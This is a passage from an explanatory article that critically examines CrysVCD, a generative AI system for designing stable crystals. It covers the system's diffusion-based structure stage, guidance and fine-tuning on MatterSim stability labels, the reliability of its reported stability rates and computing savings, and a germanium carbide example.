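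These design choices make a large difference. On MP-20 crystals not used in training, one attempt per formula reproduced the known structure 51% of the time. Without the wrap-around rule, the match rate fell to 34%. Generating the positions first and the cell afterwards gave 37%. When the team represented the cell in a form that changes as the crystal rotates, the rate was only 2%. In a comparison on 15 compounds, DiffCSP found 73% of the structures in about ten seconds each, while USPEX, a search program based on DFT, found 53% in 12.5 hours each.

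DiffCSP's 51% match rate also limits CrysVCD, because a good formula can fail the stability tests if DiffCSP generates a poor structure for it. In their speed test, Cheng and colleagues generated one structure per formula, and one attempt misses the known structure of a real material about half the time. With 20 attempts, the match rate rises to 78%. Generating several structures per formula and keeping the one with the lowest energy would probably help.

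Some of the misses are less serious than they look. Rincón, González and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction*, point out that many formulas have several known structures and that the usual match rate counts a correct alternative as an error. They trained seven structure predictors and compared each prediction with the closest known structure for its formula. On MP-20, DiffCSP came first on four of five physical measures, including formation energy, where its median error was 0.019 eV per atom.

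Three newer models did better than DiffCSP on the fifth measure, the energy after relaxation, with median errors below 0.0002 eV per atom, against 0.008 for DiffCSP. This measure is probably the most relevant to CrysVCD, which relaxes every crystal before testing it. DiffCSP is still a reasonable choice in late 2026, but a newer predictor might raise CrysVCD's success rates.

### Guidance towards a label

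The procedure so far does not account for stability, so Cheng and colleagues add a label to each crystal during fine-tuning, such as 1 for phonon-stable and 0 for phonon-unstable. For energy above hull, they use a continuous value instead. A small extra layer converts the label into a list of numbers and adds it to the network's description of every atom. The formula generator also receives the label, attached to its opening marker, so it can learn which formulas tend to give stable crystals.

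To request a stable crystal, a user sets the label accordingly. The team strengthens the label's effect with classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for image generators. It works on the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. For each coordinate, the score gives the direction and strength of the shift that would make the structure more probable. At every denoising step the network computes the score twice, once with the label and once with zeros in its place, and combines the results:

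guided score = w · (score with label) + (1 − w) · (score without label).

*On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the same formula and explains the weight w. At w = 0 the label has no effect, at w = 1 it has its ordinary effect, and above 1 it has a stronger effect. CrysVCD uses w = 2, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes stable crystals from the model's general output. The guided score is the score with the label, plus that score minus the score without the label. If an atom's score along one axis is 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, the guided score is 0.7.

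In terms of probability, the guided model samples from

p_w(X, L | label) ∝ p(label | X, L)^w · p(X, L).

Suppose two structures are equally common in the model's general output, but the first has a 90% chance of being stable and the second has 60%. With w = 1, the model generates them in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, so the first makes up 60% of their combined output. With w = 2, the ratio is 0.81 to 0.36, and its share rises to 69%. This calculation is idealised, since a real network's combined score need not correspond to any exact probability of this kind, as Ho and Salimans note.

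Raising the guidance weight above 1 can make the output fit the label better but reduce its diversity, according to *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026). Ho and Salimans measured the same trade-off in images, though they define the weight differently, so CrysVCD's weight of 2 corresponds to 1 in their paper. For a crystal generator, the risk is that much of the output will resemble a few safe structures.

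### Training on its own output

The labels come from a procedure that Cheng and colleagues call concurrent learning:

1. The team trains CrysVCD on MP-20 without any stability labels.
2. CrysVCD generates a varied set of new crystals.
3. MatterSim relaxes each crystal and computes its energy above hull or its phonon frequencies, and the result determines the label.
4. The team fine-tunes CrysVCD on the labelled crystals, both stable and unstable. For DiffCSP, they halve the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

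The unstable crystals are essential because MP-20 contains only materials within about 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, so a model trained on it alone has almost no examples of high-energy structures to learn from. If every training crystal had the label "stable", the scores with and without the label would be nearly the same, and guidance would have almost no difference to amplify.

The preprint calls the scheme a closed loop but describes a single round of generating, labelling and fine-tuning for stability. Further rounds could let the model learn from its remaining mistakes.

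Han and colleagues discuss other ways to train a generator for phonon stability. They consider standard reinforcement learning impractical because it needs almost instant feedback and phonon calculations are slow. They recommend training on pairs of stable and unstable crystals with precomputed phonons. CrysVCD's fine-tuning also avoids waiting for phonon calculations during training, since the team computes all the labels beforehand.

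For the energy test, the team used a small version of MatterSim, with the Materials Project's hull and the threshold of 0.1 eV per atom. For the phonon test, they used a larger version, and a crystal failed if it had any imaginary frequency above 0.01 terahertz (THz) or if its atoms hadn't settled after 200 relaxation steps.

A cut-off of 0.01 THz is strict. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) uses 0.3 THz, which it describes as MatterSim's standard threshold. But another of the team's settings may make the test more lenient. To measure how stiffly the atoms are held, the team displaces them by 0.1 ångström, ten times as far as Han and colleagues do. If a crystal sits on a very low ridge in energy, a displacement that long may carry an atom across the dip beside the ridge and up the slope beyond, making the unstable crystal look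 stable.

### The reported rates

Even before fine-tuning, CrysVCD's crystals tended to have lower energies above hull than those DiffCSP generated by itself. Fine-tuning lowered the energies further. Cheng and colleagues report that 85% of the fine-tuned model's crystals met the 0.1 eV threshold, but they don't give the figure before fine-tuning in their text. They also report that fine-tuning raised the share of phonon-stable crystals from 49% to 68%.

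MIT News calls the 68% "mechanical stability". In materials science, that term often means only that a crystal resists being stretched or sheared as a whole. This is a weaker test than the phonon test, because a crystal can pass it and still have imaginary frequencies.

The release's term for the 85% figure, "metastability", is more misleading. The release says it measures whether a material stays in a stable state when undisturbed, but the figure reflects only the energy above hull. Betala and colleagues warn that an energy within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull doesn't guarantee true metastability.

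The preprint describes separate fine-tuning for each goal, so the 85% and the 68% come from different models and different sets of crystals. Multiplying them to get 58% therefore doesn't give the share of crystals that pass both tests. That share needn't fall between 53% and 68% either, since that range would hold only if both rates described the same crystals. The model tuned for low energy may produce many phonon-unstable crystals, and the model tuned for phonon stability may produce many that lie far above the hull.

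Negative formation energy only weakly predicts phonon stability. Han and colleagues found that 67% of generated crystals with positive formation energy were phonon-unstable, compared with 53% of those with negative formation energy. Steering a generator towards a target property can also reduce phonon stability. Without a target, 45% of the crystals MatterGen generated were phonon-stable. When the same team set particular band gaps as targets, the share fell to between 19% and 41%.

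CrysVCD's design allows several labels at once, by adding their lists of numbers. Fine-tuning a single model on both kinds of stability and testing each crystal for both would give the missing figure.

### Comparison with other generators

Han and colleagues also used MatterSim for their phonon tests, so their results allow a rough comparison:

| Generator | Phonon-stable at 0.01 THz | Phonon-stable at 0.1 THz |
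|---|---|---|
| DiffCSP | 27.9% | 43.9% |
| MatterGen | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| MatterGen, larger training set | 43.0% | 57.9% |
| CrysVCD before fine-tuning | 49% | not reported |
| CrysVCD after fine-tuning | 68% | not reported |

Even before fine-tuning, CrysVCD scores higher at 0.01 THz than every other generator in the study. Its 21-point lead over DiffCSP is surprisingly large, since CrysVCD uses DiffCSP to place the atoms, though better chemical formulas may explain part of the lead.

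Differences between the tests may explain much of the rest. About 16% of DiffCSP's crystals fail at 0.01 THz but pass at 0.1 THz. Their imaginary frequencies are so small that a different supercell or a longer displacement could decide whether they pass. Han and colleagues removed crystals that were already in the training data. They also left out crystals that failed to relax, but CrysVCD counts those as unstable, which lowers its stability rate.

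The mix of materials also affects the stability rate. In the same study, more than 65% of the generated crystals containing elements such as oxygen, fluorine or chlorine were phonon-unstable, and weak instabilities were more common in insulators than in metals. CrysVCD has separate formula generators for alloys and ionic compounds, so the team has to choose how many formulas to take from each, but the preprint's text doesn't give the proportion. A batch with more alloys would probably have a higher stability rate, whether or not the charge rule helped.

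The rise from 49% to 68% is better evidence, because the team used the same test before and after fine-tuning. The text doesn't include the number of crystals tested. The standard error of the 19-point difference would be about 2 points with 1,000 crystals in each group, and about 7 points with 100.

### Labels and grades from the same potential

MatterSim both supplies the labels for fine-tuning and evaluates the result, so the reliability of the 68% figure depends on MatterSim's accuracy and on whether fine-tuning exploits its errors.

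Yang, Hu and colleagues developed the potential at Microsoft Research and described it in *MatterSim* (2024). According to *UniFFBench* (2025), the potential can handle any combination of the first 89 elements, at temperatures up to 5,000 kelvin and pressures up to 1,000 gigapascals. Its training data include many crystals with displaced atoms. Han and colleagues suggest that this is why it predicts phonons well, since phonons depend on how a crystal's energy changes when its atoms move.

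The main evidence for MatterSim's accuracy comes from *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (Loew, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven potentials against about 10,000 DFT phonon calculations. MatterSim was the most accurate, with an average error of about 0.35 THz in a crystal's highest phonon frequency, half the difference between the results of two common kinds of DFT.

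Two potentials that ranked above MatterSim on a leaderboard for energy-based stability did badly on a phonon benchmark. ORB correctly classified 15% of the phonon-stable crystals as stable, and eqV2-M only 7%. MatterSim was therefore a sensible choice for the phonon test. But the benchmark contained only non-magnetic semiconductors, while more than half of CrysVCD's training compounds are alloys.

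MatterSim is also weak at identifying unstable crystals among AI-generated ones. Han and colleagues ran DFT phonon calculations on a validation set of 120 generated crystals. With a cut-off of 0.01 THz, MatterSim correctly classified 98% of the stable crystals and 75% of the unstable ones. A stricter cut-off of 0.001 THz did not identify any more of the unstable ones.

These error rates allow a rough estimate of how many of CrysVCD's labels are wrong. Before fine-tuning, 49 out of 100 crystals from the model pass MatterSim's check. We would expect that number if DFT found 33 of the 100 stable, because MatterSim would pass 32 of those and 17 of the 67 unstable ones. About a third of the crystals labelled "stable" would then be unstable, and fine-tuning would train the model to produce crystals like those too.

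By the same reasoning, the fine-tuned model's measured rate of 68% would correspond to a true rate of about 59% if MatterSim still passed a quarter of the unstable crystals, or about 45% if the crystals that pass contained the same proportion of errors as the "stable" labels did. Both figures are well above 33%, so fine-tuning probably increased the share of phonon-stable crystals.

The true rate could be lower still, because fine-tuning rewards any crystal that MatterSim passes. The model may learn to generate unstable crystals that MatterSim wrongly passes, which would look like an improvement when measured with MatterSim.

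A different grader could detect the problem. On the same validation set, a newer potential called eSEN-30M-OAM correctly classified 83% of the stable crystals and 88% of the unstable ones. It took 990 seconds per crystal, compared with 144 for MatterSim, so grading 200 crystals would take about 55 hours. Another potential, PET-OAM-XL, correctly classified 97% of the unstable crystals but misclassified 69% of the stable ones. DFT calculations on a random sample of CrysVCD's output would be the most convincing check. Cheng and colleagues used DFT for some of the materials they selected for their properties, but they report no such check on the overall stability rates in their text.

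### The check on energies above hull

The preprint's supplement tests MatterSim's energies only on crystals from the MP-20 training set. DFT calculations had already placed all of these within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and most of MatterSim's values also fell below that threshold. This shows that MatterSim rarely rejects a crystal close to the hull, but not how often it accepts one far from it, because the test included no such crystals.

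Errors of that kind matter more for generated crystals, many of which lie far from the hull. A better check would use DFT on a sample of CrysVCD's output that includes crystals MatterSim places on both sides of the threshold. In Loew and colleagues' benchmark, MatterSim's energies differed from DFT by 0.029 eV per atom on average, nearly a third of the 0.1 eV threshold. An error of that size wouldn't move a crystal at 0.01 or 0.3 eV across the threshold, but it could move one at 0.08 or 0.12.

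The team compared each candidate's MatterSim energy with a hull built from DFT energies, which may add another error to the computed distance from the hull. Betala and colleagues warn that this mixture leads to systematic inconsistencies, because a potential and DFT may not share the same energy scale. They recompute the whole hull with the same potential they use for the candidates, so that errors common to the hull and the candidates partly cancel.

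The earlier example of A₂X shows the effect. Its energy was −0.54 eV per atom, 0.06 above the competing mixture of AX and A. Suppose a potential predicts energies 0.03 too low for both A₂X and AX but gets element A right. A₂X then comes out at −0.57 and appears to be only 0.03 above the DFT hull. If we also recompute AX with the potential, the mixture falls to −0.62 and A₂X lies 0.05 above it, much closer to the correct 0.06.

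CrysVCD's 85% could be too high or too low. The check on MP-20 suggests that the error isn't large for familiar materials, so the estimate is plausible, but its margin of error is unknown.

The preprint's main figure on energies shows two fine-tuned versions, with thresholds of 0 and −0.05 eV. A crystal with a negative value would lie below the known hull and be more stable than every known competitor. The text doesn't specify which version reached 85%.

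### Stable, new and distinct

A generator could score well on the energy test by copying its training data, because nearly everything in MP-20 would pass. Researchers therefore often report the share of output that is stable, unique (not a duplicate of another generated crystal) and novel (absent from known databases). The preprint's text does not give this share for CrysVCD.

This omission makes the 85% hard to interpret. Suppose a model generates 1,000 crystals and 850 pass. If 400 of those are already in a database and another 200 are duplicates, only 250 are new, distinct crystals. A model with a 50% pass rate but few known or duplicate crystals could produce more.

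CrysVCD's fine-tuning and guidance weight may reduce novelty, since both push the model towards more conservative output. Betala and colleagues found that, across 12 generators, higher stability went with lower novelty and diversity on average. After fine-tuning CrysVCD for heat conduction and dielectric constant, the team showed that it can produce crystals outside MP-20, but a few selected examples aren't enough to estimate how often it does so.

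The answer would also depend on the database. A crystal missing from MP-20 may be in the full Materials Project, or in the collection of about 5 million structures that Betala and colleagues use. They found that using a small reference set can greatly overstate novelty and stability.

### Plugging into other generators

Mingda Li, one of the professors behind CrysVCD, told MIT News that it can plug into "any kind of model" and make that model's output more stable. Li compared material-generating models to DVDs and CrysVCD to the DVD player.

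The formula generator is the easiest part of CrysVCD to combine with other tools. It outputs a list of atoms, so any program that builds a structure from such a list could replace DiffCSP. Cheng and colleagues name genetic algorithms, particle-swarm searches and language models as options. All seven predictors that Rincón and colleagues compared accept a formula as input, so there are many candidates.

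Separating the formula from the structure is also an established idea. Metni and colleagues describe two earlier systems that each did half of the task. MatGAN generated only charge-balanced compositions, and CCCGAN generated crystals for a given composition.

Some generators would need more work. DiffCSP++, a version of DiffCSP that enforces symmetry, also needs a space group, which a separate program would have to predict because CrysVCD doesn't supply it. A model that normally generates formula and structure together would have to take the formula as an input instead of generating it, and its developers might need to retrain it for structure prediction.

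Fine-tuning for stability is harder to transfer. The new structure generator would need an extra layer for the labels, and someone would have to generate crystals with it, label them and retrain it. The 85% and the 68% both come from fine-tuned models, so attaching only the formula generator would not reproduce those results.

In the preprint, the team tests the plug-in claim on one generator, DiffCSP, and attributes the lower energies before fine-tuning to charge balance. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because CrysVCD also leaves out lanthanides and other elements, takes its alloys and ionic compounds from separate networks, and learns which valences are common. The team could measure the filter's effect by running the same system with and without it.

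DiffCSP is also a favourable test case, because a specialised formula generator has more to improve in it than in most other systems. Jiao and colleagues designed it for known formulas and extended it to generate atom types as well. They list the formulas it generates as a limitation, since 83% passed their validity check on MP-20, compared with 87% for an older generator, CDVAE.

According to the MIT News release, which goes further than the preprint, the journal article shows that CrysVCD allowed several commonly used models to meet the valence rules more often. This suggests the formula stage works with more than one generator, although a structure generator given only balanced formulas will meet the charge rule more often almost by definition. The release doesn't name the models or report how much their stability improved. The gain from charge balance alone is probably small for most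 of them, because most formulas from current generators already balance.

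## How much computing the early check saves

An early charge check could save computing even if it does little to improve stability, because a program can reject a bad formula before building the crystal. Weiliang Luo, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a typical diffusion model needs something like 1,000 steps to create one material. With CrysVCD at the start, fellow researcher Hao Tang added, "you can think of it like five steps."

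CrysVCD's four or five steps write only the formula. DiffCSP then arranges the atoms in about 1,000 denoising steps, so a finished crystal needs about 1,005 steps. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues claim only a "comparable inference time", meaning that CrysVCD takes about as long as other generators. In their speed test, writing the formulas added little to the total time.

### Checking early and checking late

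Most generators produce the formula and the structure together, so a program can check the charges only after all 1,000 steps. If a share p of the output is charge-balanced, each balanced crystal takes 1000/p steps on average. CrysVCD can discard an unbalanced formula after about five steps. If a share q of its formulas are balanced, it generates an average of 1/q formulas for each one that passes, then runs the diffusion model once, for a total of about 1000 + 5/q steps.

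In an invented example, half of the output balances in both cases, so p = q = 0.5. Late checking then takes 2,000 steps per balanced crystal and early checking takes 1,010, a saving of almost half.

Real generators balance far more often than that, although the exact share depends on the test. John, Jelfs and colleagues (2026), in *OxiGen*, measured it without counting alloys, for which charge balance means little. The table sets their result for DiffCSP beside earlier ones:

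| Test | DiffCSP output that passes (p) | Steps per passing crystal, checked late |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded valence, metallic compounds exempt (Mastej and colleagues) | 93.1% | 1,074 |
| DiffCSP's original validity check (Jiao and colleagues) | 83.3% | 1,201 |
| Alloys left out (John and colleagues) | 78.5% | 1,274 |
| Only valences that make up at least half of an element's records (Mastej and colleagues) | 48.9% | 2,045 |

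The preprint's text doesn't give q for CrysVCD. A rough stand-in is 0.39, the share of formulas whose charges added up to zero in a version of OxiGen that generates elements with valences but has nothing to make them balance. With that value, early checking takes about 1,013 steps, which is 6% fewer than late checking by the first test and 21% fewer by the third. The value of q hardly matters, because writing a formula takes so little computing. If only one in ten balanced, early checking would still take 1,050 steps.

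The last row of the table shows where a separate formula stage could help most. A late check throws away more crystals when the rule is stricter, so requiring common valences would make early checking about twice as efficient. CrysVCD doesn't apply such a rule, and there is good reason to hesitate, because only 60% of MP-20 would pass it.

This arithmetic also explains why Cheng and colleagues use the phrase "orders-of-magnitude" for valence checking in the preprint's abstract. A conventional generator takes 1,000 steps to produce a formula that a program can check and CrysVCD takes about five, so each check takes about 200 times less computing. The computing needed for a finished crystal barely changes, because every formula that passes still goes through the diffusion model.

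Late checking doesn't waste much time either. SMACT takes 12 to 26 milliseconds per formula on one processor core, so a user can remove unbalanced crystals before any expensive stability test and lose only the time spent generating them. John and colleagues generated 128 crystals in 310 seconds, or 2.4 seconds each, using a model built on MatterGen and one GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models). In their test, 81% of MatterGen's own crystals balanced. At those rates, generating unbalanced crystals adds about half a second for each balanced one.

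### Balancing the charges during diffusion

OxiGen takes a third approach and enforces charge balance inside the diffusion model. It generates an element and a valence for every atom, along with the positions and the cell. At each denoising step, a program goes through the atoms in order and keeps a running total of the charge. It allows a choice only if the remaining atoms can still bring the total back to zero.

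Suppose a cell has three atoms, each either Na⁺ or O²⁻. If the first two are Na⁺, their total charge is +2 and the third must be O²⁻. If the first is O²⁻, the other two must be Na⁺. The program also weights each choice by how probable the balanced completions are, so it draws from the network's predictions with the unbalanced combinations removed.

Every crystal OxiGen generates is balanced, and the extra calculation adds 6.5% to the generation time. That works out to about 1,065 steps per balanced crystal, so CrysVCD's approach uses slightly less computing. OxiGen has the advantage that the formula and structure can influence each other as they form.

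John and colleagues also ran the with-and-without comparison that the CrysVCD preprint lacks. They trained otherwise identical models and measured the share of crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull:

- With elements alone, 47.5% were stable.
- With elements and valences but no balance rule, 49.7% were stable.
- With the balance rule as well, 52.6% were stable.

These are averages over five training runs, which typically varied by 2 to 3 points, so the overall gain is probably real. It reduces the number of candidates a user must test for each stable crystal from 2.11 to 1.90, or 10%. But part of the gain came from stable crystals that were already known or were duplicates, since the share that were stable, new and distinct rose only from 25.2% to 26.4%. If the balance rule has a similar effect in CrysVCD, it saves some testing, but not much.

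### The 90% that goes on validation

Testing matters more than generation because it takes most of the computing. Cheng told MIT News that validation, especially of stability, uses about 90% of the computing needed to create usable materials and can take weeks or months. If that is right, cutting the computing for generation by 6% would reduce the total by only 0.6%, and eliminating it would reduce the total by only 10%.

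The estimate is plausible. *AI-Assisted Rapid Crystal Structure Generation Towards a Target Local Environment* (2025) reports timings for another system, LEGO-xtal. Generating 1,000 crystals took one to two minutes on a GPU, while three rounds of relaxation took 20 to 55 minutes on a 96-core processor. Relaxation accounted for more than 90% of the elapsed time, although an hour on the GPU doesn't cost the same as an hour on the processor. Adding phonon tests would make generation an even smaller share of the total, since each test takes a minute or more even with a fast potential, while generating a candidate takes a few seconds at most.

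A large saving therefore has to come from testing fewer crystals that fail, and CrysVCD's fine-tuning reduces that number. When 49% of crystals are phonon-stable, a user tests an average of 1/0.49 = 2.04 candidates for each one that passes. At 68%, the average is 1.47, or 28% fewer. After correcting for MatterSim's errors with the rough estimates given earlier (33% truly stable before fine-tuning and 45% to 59% after), the saving is 27% to 44%, so those errors probably don't cancel the benefit.

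The baseline for the 28% is CrysVCD before fine-tuning, which already had the charge filter, so the figure measures the effect of fine-tuning, not the effect of the early check. The preprint's text has no phonon result for DiffCSP alone. The nearest substitute is the 27.9% from *PhononBench*, which would mean 3.58 candidates per stable crystal. However, the two papers' tests differ in ways that could account for much of the gap between their results.

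A more useful comparison would be to fine-tune DiffCSP alone on the same number of MatterSim labels, then measure the computing each system needs per stable, new and distinct crystal. If DiffCSP improved just as much, the improvement would be due to the labels and not the formula stage.

The 28% also leaves out the computing used to label the training crystals, each of which needs its own phonon test. Some of that work is useful beyond training, because a team that labels 10,000 crystals and sees 49% pass already has 4,900 stable ones. Labelling first wastes little computing if the team wants many more than that, but a team that needs only 1,000 could have found them with about 2,040 tests and no fine-tuning. The preprint's text doesn't include the number of labelled crystals, so it is unclear how large a search must be before fine-tuning saves computing overall. Cheng and colleagues have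 published their code and data, which may save other groups some of the work.

### A tenfold gain?

According to the MIT release, CrysVCD creates stable materials "an order of magnitude more efficiently" than screening after generation. This claim is broader than the preprint's, and the release includes no explanation of how the researchers calculated the figure.

Published stability rates don't support a tenfold gain for stability alone. A generator that improved tenfold to reach 68% phonon-stable crystals would have started at 6.8%, about a quarter of DiffCSP's rate in *PhononBench*. For energy above hull, John and colleagues found that 43% of DiffCSP's crystals met the 0.1 eV threshold, about half of CrysVCD's 85%. Their test used a larger set of competing compounds, which makes it harder to pass and probably exaggerates CrysVCD's advantage.

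Cheng told MIT News that earlier searches for particular properties or for stability might get a single-digit percentage of materials that fit the goal. A search with such a low success rate could improve tenfold. But that improvement would apply to searches for rare properties, and the charge check would explain only part of it.

### Selection still has to happen

The reported results support the claim that CrysVCD reduces the amount of selection needed afterwards. This is weaker than Mingda Li's statement to MIT News that the method will save computing "by removing downstream selection requirements". After fine-tuning for phonon stability, 32% of the crystals still fail MatterSim's test, and the only way to find out which ones is to test them all. Ten crystals picked without testing would include about three unstable ones on average, and there is only a 2% chance that they would include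 none.

The test is worth running because the next step usually takes far more resources. *Accelerated Discovery of Ultralow-Thermal-Conductivity Crystals* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that calculating how well a crystal conducts heat took 24.4 hours with DFT on average. If 32% of candidates are unstable, sending them all to that calculation wastes an average of nearly eight hours per candidate. A phonon test with MatterSim takes less than three minutes and would prevent most of that waste. Making a sample in a laboratory takes even more resources than the calculation.

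### What small laboratories gain

According to MIT News, large companies can afford to screen huge numbers of candidates, but many small companies and research groups can't. Heather Kulik argues that academic groups can still do well with smarter designs. She also says putting a language model first raises the share of stable materials. Li expects the method to help both large projects and smaller groups with a specific application in mind.

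A 28% reduction in testing is worth more to a group at the limit of its budget, but the total saving depends on how much computing each test needs, and machine-learned potentials have already cut that enormously. *VibroML* (2026) reports that a phonon test of hafnium dioxide took between 63 and 278 seconds on one GPU, including relaxation, depending on which of four potentials was used. At that rate, a single GPU could run roughly 300 to 1,400 such tests a day. The crystal is small and highly symmetrical, so many others would take longer. Groups without a GPU can use the web service that Han and colleagues opened alongside *PhononBench*, with the capacity to test more than 10,000 materials a day.

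A university group can also run energy tests. *Accelerated Inorganic Electrides Discovery by Generative Models and Hierarchical Screening* (2026) describes a search for electrides, materials in which some electrons occupy gaps between the atoms. Relaxing and screening MatterGen's output with MatterSim took about 400 GPU hours, or 17 days on one GPU. The screening left about 38,000 distinct compounds within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Training a generator can take little computing too, since OxiGen took about 3.5 hours on four GPUs.

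A phonon test with MatterSim takes 144 seconds on average. At that speed, finding 1,000 phonon-stable crystals would take about 82 hours at a 49% pass rate and 59 hours at the 68% rate reached with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would therefore avoid about 570 tests and save roughly one day on one GPU, not counting the labelling. If each test took a day with DFT instead, avoiding those tests would save more than a year and a half of computing.

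Few groups would run DFT on every candidate, though. The search for poor heat conductors began with nearly two million crystals from existing databases. A neural network predicted all their conductivities in about two hours. After further filtering, a machine-learned potential did the heat calculation in about 16 minutes per crystal, roughly 90 times faster than DFT, though on different hardware. The team ran DFT on only the final 73 crystals and completed the heat calculation for 59, of which 58 had the low conductivity the team wanted.

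In a search organised this way, CrysVCD's fine-tuning would save computing mainly at the stage that already uses little of it. Fine-tuning reduces the number of crystals that fail MatterSim's test, but DFT is run only on those that pass. A group with enough computing time to run DFT on 73 crystals would still run it on 73. It would need fewer DFT runs only if a larger share of the crystals that pass MatterSim also passed DFT, which the preprint's text doesn't report.

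## Two searches for chip materials

To find crystals that are useful as well as stable, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned CrysVCD for two properties that matter in computer chips. One version is for finding crystals that conduct heat well, and the other is for finding crystals that respond strongly to an electric field. The preprint highlights one candidate from each search: germanium carbide (GeC) for heat and a cobalt tin oxide (CoSnO₂) for electric fields.

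The interest in materials that conduct heat well comes partly from data centres. Ju Li told MIT News that their energy use has grown enormously and that 30% of it goes to cooling. Better conductors would carry heat away from the chips more efficiently, but they could save only part of that 30%, because the chips would produce about as much heat as before and the building would still have to remove it.

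Inside a chip, the material often also has to be an electrical insulator, or it would short-circuit the wiring. That rules out metals, because their moving electrons carry both heat and current. Diamond conducts heat better than any other insulator, but it is expensive.

### Why some crystals conduct heat well

In an insulator, phonons carry the heat. Atoms vibrate more strongly in the hot part of a crystal, and the vibrations spread as waves into the colder parts. Thermal conductivity, κ, measures how readily a material conducts heat, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK). If one face of a one-metre cube is 1 kelvin hotter than the opposite face, κ is the number of watts that flow through the cube. At room temperature, silicon's conductivity is about 150 W/mK and diamond's is about 2,000.

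A simple estimate is

κ ≈ ⅓ · C · v² · τ,

where C is the heat capacity of a given volume (the heat it takes up per degree of warming), v is the speed of the phonons and τ is their lifetime, the average time before a collision. The speed appears twice because faster phonons deliver their energy sooner and also travel further between collisions. For accurate results, a program adds up the contribution of every vibration pattern separately, as Muthaiah and Garg (2021), in *First principles investigation of high thermal conductivity in hexagonal germanium carbide(2H-GeC)*, do for one of the materials discussed below.

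Phonons travel faster in crystals with light atoms and strong bonds, just as a light weight on a stiff spring vibrates quickly. Their speed grows with the square root of bond stiffness divided by atomic mass. If every atom were four times heavier and the bonds stayed the same, the phonons would travel half as fast. With C and τ unchanged, κ would fall to a quarter of its original value.

Simple unit cells help phonons last longer. A cell with n atoms has 3n families of vibrations. Three are acoustic, with neighbouring atoms moving together, as in a sound wave. The rest are optical, with atoms in the same cell moving against each other, usually at higher frequencies. Phonons collide by merging or splitting, and two can merge only if their frequencies add up to that of an available vibration. A two-atom cell has six families and a twelve-atom cell has 36, so a phonon in the larger cell has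 many more ways to collide.

### Training on an expert selection

Cheng and colleagues used these rules to select a training set from MP-20. They chose crystals with light elements, strong covalent or mixed bonding and fewer than 12 atoms per cell, and left out metals and substances that are normally gases. They then fine-tuned CrysVCD on this selection with conductivity as the label and set a target of 100 W/mK. They trained the structure generator at a fifth of the learning rate used for stability, which helps the model keep what it learned from the full dataset.

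Computing thermal conductivity takes more work than the phonon test. The phonon test treats bonds as perfect springs, but phonons in such a crystal would never collide, and its conductivity would have no limit. The program therefore also has to calculate how the stiffness of each bond changes as the atoms move. It does this by displacing atoms in pairs, which requires many more force calculations. The team used MatterSim for these calculations when screening candidates, and DFT to check the results.

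MatterSim was less accurate on the expert-selected crystals than on materials in general, with an error of 0.86 compared with 0.58. For a single crystal, this error is the difference between the MatterSim and DFT values divided by their average. An error of 0.86 corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 2.5, and 0.58 to a factor of about 1.8. MatterSim could therefore predict 40 or 250 W/mK for a crystal with a DFT conductivity of 100 W/mK.

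The team explains that the selection favours high conductivities, where errors tend to grow. MatterSim's values still correlate with DFT's, so they can help researchers decide which crystals to examine first. But they can't reliably show whether a particular crystal meets a target of 100.

After fine-tuning, CrysVCD's output shifted towards higher thermal conductivities and roughly matched the expert selection. This match would be expected, because the model was fine-tuned on that selection. The preprint's text doesn't give the share of crystals above 100 W/mK. It would be useful to compare the fine-tuned model's output with the original model's output after applying the experts' rules to it. If the filtered output contained as many good heat conductors, the fine-tuning would have added little.

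### Germanium carbide, a rediscovery

The GeC crystal that the team highlights has a hexagonal structure where each atom has four neighbours of the other element. The preprint reports a thermal conductivity of 183 W/mK and a band gap of 2.34 eV, large enough that the pure crystal carries very little current. According to the methods section, the team verified its high-conductivity candidates with DFT, so the conductivity value is probably free of MatterSim's error.

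Germanium atoms are about six times as heavy as carbon atoms, and this difference helps the material conduct heat. The germanium atoms dominate the slow acoustic vibrations and the carbon atoms dominate the fast optical ones, which leaves a wide frequency gap between the two kinds of vibration. Two acoustic phonons often can't merge into an optical one because their combined frequency is too low, so they collide less often and carry heat further.

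CrysVCD generated GeC even though the compound is not in its training set, MP-20. GeC is in the full Materials Project. At least two groups had already computed its heat conduction, although Cheng and colleagues write that nobody had studied it systematically.

Lindsay, Broido and Reinecke (2013), in *Phonon-isotope scattering and thermal conductivity in materials with a large isotope effect*, studied the cubic form and found a thermal conductivity of more than 1,500 W/mK for a sample in which each element consists of a single isotope. Muthaiah and Garg then studied the hexagonal form, which CrysVCD generated. For a pure-isotope crystal, they computed 1,396 W/mK along one axis and 1,135 W/mK along the other. For a crystal with the natural mix of isotopes, they computed 255 and 233 W/mK.

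The isotopes make such a difference because natural germanium has five of them, scattered at random through the crystal, and their differences in mass deflect phonons. Lindsay and colleagues calculate that purifying the isotopes would raise the conductivity of cubic GeC by 450%, one of the two largest effects they found in any material.

The preprint's text doesn't specify whether the 183 allows for isotopes. If it does, the comparable values from Muthaiah and Garg's earlier work are only 27% to 39% higher. If it doesn't, their comparable values are more than six times as high, and at least one of the calculations has a serious problem.

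The two teams used different versions of DFT, which would easily explain a moderate difference. Muthaiah and Garg's version gives a unit cell 3.19 ångströms wide. *Polymorphism of group-IV carbides* (Jankousky, Garrity and Stevanović, 2023) reports 3.25 ångströms, using the same version as Cheng and colleagues. Longer bonds are usually softer, which slows the phonons.

GeC is therefore a rediscovery. It still counts in CrysVCD's favour, because the crystal was outside its training data and independent calculations had already identified it as a good heat conductor. But a chemist could have reached the same formula by replacing the silicon in silicon carbide, a well-known heat conductor, with germanium, the element directly below it in the periodic table. The result is little evidence that CrysVCD can find materials that simple substitution would miss.

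### GeC fails the energy test

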